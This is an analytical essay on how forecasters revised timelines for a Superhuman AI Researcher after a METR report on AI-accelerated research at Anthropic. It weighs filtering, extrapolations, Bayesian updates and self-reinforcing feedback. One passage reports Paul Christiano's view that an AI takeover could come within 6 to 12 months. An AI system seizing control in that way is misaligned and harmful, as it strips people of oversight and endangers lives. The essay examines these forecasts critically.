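Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. They concluded from the report that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to 1.7 times its historical level. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, that result had less than a 4% chance.

The group also compared this result with *AI 2027*, its scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the group used its model to reproduce the scenario's approximate trends and found that OpenBrain's overall pace would reach 1.7x in about April 2027. If the estimate is right, Anthropic reached that level in early November 2026, about five months earlier. Early in the scenario, AI lets OpenBrain do a week and a half's algorithmic work in a week, but this speeds up overall progress by less than 1.5x because better algorithms account for only part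 of a model's progress.

Lifland and colleagues revised their dates using a method called filtering. Their model runs many simulations, each with different values drawn from ranges the forecasters consider plausible. They left those ranges unchanged and kept only the simulations in which AI had raised the pace to 1.7x by November 2026. Half of these simulations reached a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027.

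A single condition leaves futures with very different histories in the sample. AI might have begun to help only that summer, with its effect doubling every few weeks, or it might have helped for years, with its effect growing slowly. Both futures would meet the condition in November and then diverge. When Lifland and colleagues also required AI to have raised the pace to 1.2x in May, the forecasts became later, because in most of the futures that met the November condition, AI's effect had been growing faster than the two conditions together imply.

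Filtering also treats the 1.7x as exact. Suppose a forecaster's best guess before the report was 1.2x, with a standard deviation of 0.28, which gives about a 4% chance of 1.7x or more. If she thinks METR's evidence has a standard error of 0.4, her combined estimate should be about 1.36x. Lifland and colleagues could reply that the earlier guess came from a model they no longer fully trust. That is fair, but it also weakens the filtered forecast, which comes from the same model's most unusual runs.

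In the median of those runs, AI already matched a median human researcher in research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth doing, in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on tasks with checkable answers. But researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic described their agents in ways that suggest AI was still weaker than that at open-ended research, so the filtered model probably starts from too high a level.

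Lifland and colleagues also used several simpler methods:

| Method | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, using the 1.7x for November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
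| Extending staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of feedback | Some time in 2027, if the feedback sustains itself |

The straight-line method depends least on what caused the acceleration. It uses only the recent, faster rate of improvement and assumes that AI won't speed up progress any further. The chart METR published shows Anthropic's index rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. If a Superhuman AI Researcher were 25 points away, a figure chosen here for illustration, it would take 20 months at the old rate and about 10 at the new one. That distance is hard to estimate because nobody has a well-tested scale that relates ECI points to research taste.

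The self-report method is the closest to the anchor the group preferred in August, and it gives the latest date. It still implies faster progress than before, because it puts a Superhuman AI Researcher at about when Kokotajlo's simple formula had put the Automated Coder, an easier milestone. But the move to 2027 came partly from the group's use of other methods, not just from new figures in the old one.

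In August, Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Now all the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors want companies to slow down, and doing so could delay the milestones by years without showing that the forecasts were wrong.

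The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They tried to explain why their August model had missed the acceleration, but reached no strong conclusions. Until they know why, it is hard to tell whether filtering would fix the model, because filtering can correct its inputs but not its structure.

### How far one report should move a forecast

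The two figures that the group took from METR's report don't have equal support. As 凤凰网 and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, both note, readers have much less public evidence for AI's 80% share than for the 1.9x rise in pace. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI.)

Suppose that before the report, a forecaster gave a 20% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by the end of 2027. She would raise it to 80% if she knew that the 1.7x was right, and keep it at 20% otherwise. If she gives the 1.7x a 60% chance of being right, her new forecast is 56%. If she gives it a 30% chance, her forecast is 38%. Both are large increases, but only the first makes arrival by the end of 2027 more likely than not. A forecaster who relied on the straight-line method could change her forecast more, since that method doesn't require the 80% estimate.

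Readers' reactions varied about as widely as this calculation suggests. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of rapid self-improvement, who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who is much more worried, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He thinks the forecasters who revised their dates moved them in the right direction, but worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He also asks why the report changed their forecasts so much when the AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for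 months.

Some of that evidence was public. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5x or more in September and at about 1.7x in October. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. A forecaster who had believed Anthropic's figures would have needed to change little in November. However, the AI Futures Project had made its previous forecasts in August, before Anthropic published either figure, and had some reason to wait until outsiders had examined the company's claims.

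Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, takes a more alarming view. He gave three days of talks in November, and Mowshowitz summarises his position in a related podcast as a prediction of very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants companies to pause until safety and security are much better. Speaking for himself, he told his audience there was "a reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. A reasonable chance can be well below 50%, so he wasn't necessarily predicting that this would happen. Mother Jones describes his view as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom expect them to be a few years away.

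Many of these forecasters were responding to the same report, and Mother Jones points out that they belong to a small community, so they did not reach their new views independently. Someone who has already read a report learns little more about AI from seeing five other people shorten their timelines after reading it.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

The earliest dates depend on AI speeding up its own development at an increasing rate. That isn't guaranteed, because each improvement usually takes more work to find than the last.

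Suppose AI software doubles in quality over 12 months, and that each doubling also doubles the amount of research AI can do. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next one will take 9 months and the one after that less than 7, so progress keeps accelerating. If each takes 2.5 times as much, the next one will take 15 months, and progress slows down despite the help from AI.

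Computing for experiments can change the result. If it stays constant and matters as much as labour, as in the earlier equal-weight model, doubling the labour makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. The doubling that needed 1.5 times as much research would then take almost 13 months instead of 9. In this example, the limit on computing makes otherwise self-sustaining feedback die away.

In Davidson's toy model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. The forecast depends mostly on that condition, and an acceleration to 1.7x or 2x isn't enough to establish it. A company could reach 2x with useful assistants and then stay there if further gains became harder to find as fast as the assistants improved.

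Even self-sustaining feedback takes time, because companies have to train new models to benefit from better algorithms. When the AI Futures Project added this step to its model in August, very fast transitions became less likely in its forecasts. Halstead also allowed a 25% chance that unknown delays would make the transition from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI take at least six months.

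### Later dates and different milestones

Similar assumptions can produce dates much later than 2027. In February 2026, METR published Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which has only eight inputs. It predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. However, Kwa's forecast predates most of the year's evidence of acceleration, and 99% automation is a different milestone from a Superhuman AI Researcher.

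Mowshowitz points out that forecasts are hard to compare when they concern different milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to excel only at AI research, and could exist while AI was still worse than good lawyers or teachers. Mowshowitz expects it to lead quickly to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, because companies would use it to build better systems. A forecaster who doubts this could expect automated AI research in 2027 but think AI will take many more years to surpass experts in other fields.

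### How *AI 2027* has fared

Forecasters can also check a method by comparing its earlier predictions with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for their own scenario. They estimated in February that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% when averaging over individual predictions instead of categories. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In August, with more data, the group raised its overall estimate to roughly 70–90%.

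This gives another way to forecast. In the scenario, which begins in April 2025, AI automates all coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months later. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 months, until late 2027. The method tests many predictions at once, but it assumes that the scenario's events are in the right order and will all be delayed by the same proportion.

The measures advanced at different rates. AI's uplift to software research scored 17%, while a combined measure of AI companies' revenue and valuations scored 80%. By the time of the Second Thoughts discussion, revenue was ahead of the scenario and valuations were about on schedule.

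The 17% is easy to misread because it compares Kokotajlo and Lifland's newest estimate of uplift with the scenario's original starting figure, which they later decided was too high. As an invented example, suppose they first thought AI made research 12% faster and expected this to rise to 24%. Later, they decided the true figures were 5% at the start and 14% now. The rise from the original 12% to 14% is 2 of the expected 12 points, which gives a score of 17%. The rise from the corrected 5% is 9 points, or 75% of what they expected.

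Kokotajlo says that the real uplift grew at about the expected rate but from a lower level. This is a much smaller error about the pace of progress than a score of 17% suggests, but forecasters still have to allow for it because a lower starting point delays every later milestone. The error also shows how poorly anyone could measure uplift, which became the group's preferred anchor six months later.

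The grades are hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. At 75% of the predicted pace, the 19 months from April 2025 to early November 2026 would have brought the world only to the scenario's June 2026, almost five months behind. AI companies may have been behind on most measures and ahead on uplift, the one that matters most for feedback. But uplift had been the weakest measure in February, and nobody can observe it directly. Part of the apparent ten-month change could come from error in the estimates.

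One wrong input can throw off a forecast even when the others are accurate. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, which estimated how much computing human-level AI would need. The forecasts were close on spending and the price of computing, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. According to the review, the true rate was 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second.

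The hardest test of *AI 2027* is also still to come. One reader of Second Thoughts describes it as two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap after that, and argues that the first doesn't imply the second. Newman agrees that the rival views of AI lead to similar predictions until AI becomes very powerful. Lifland expects some evidence to distinguish them before then, but worries that people will overlook it because it may not be obvious.
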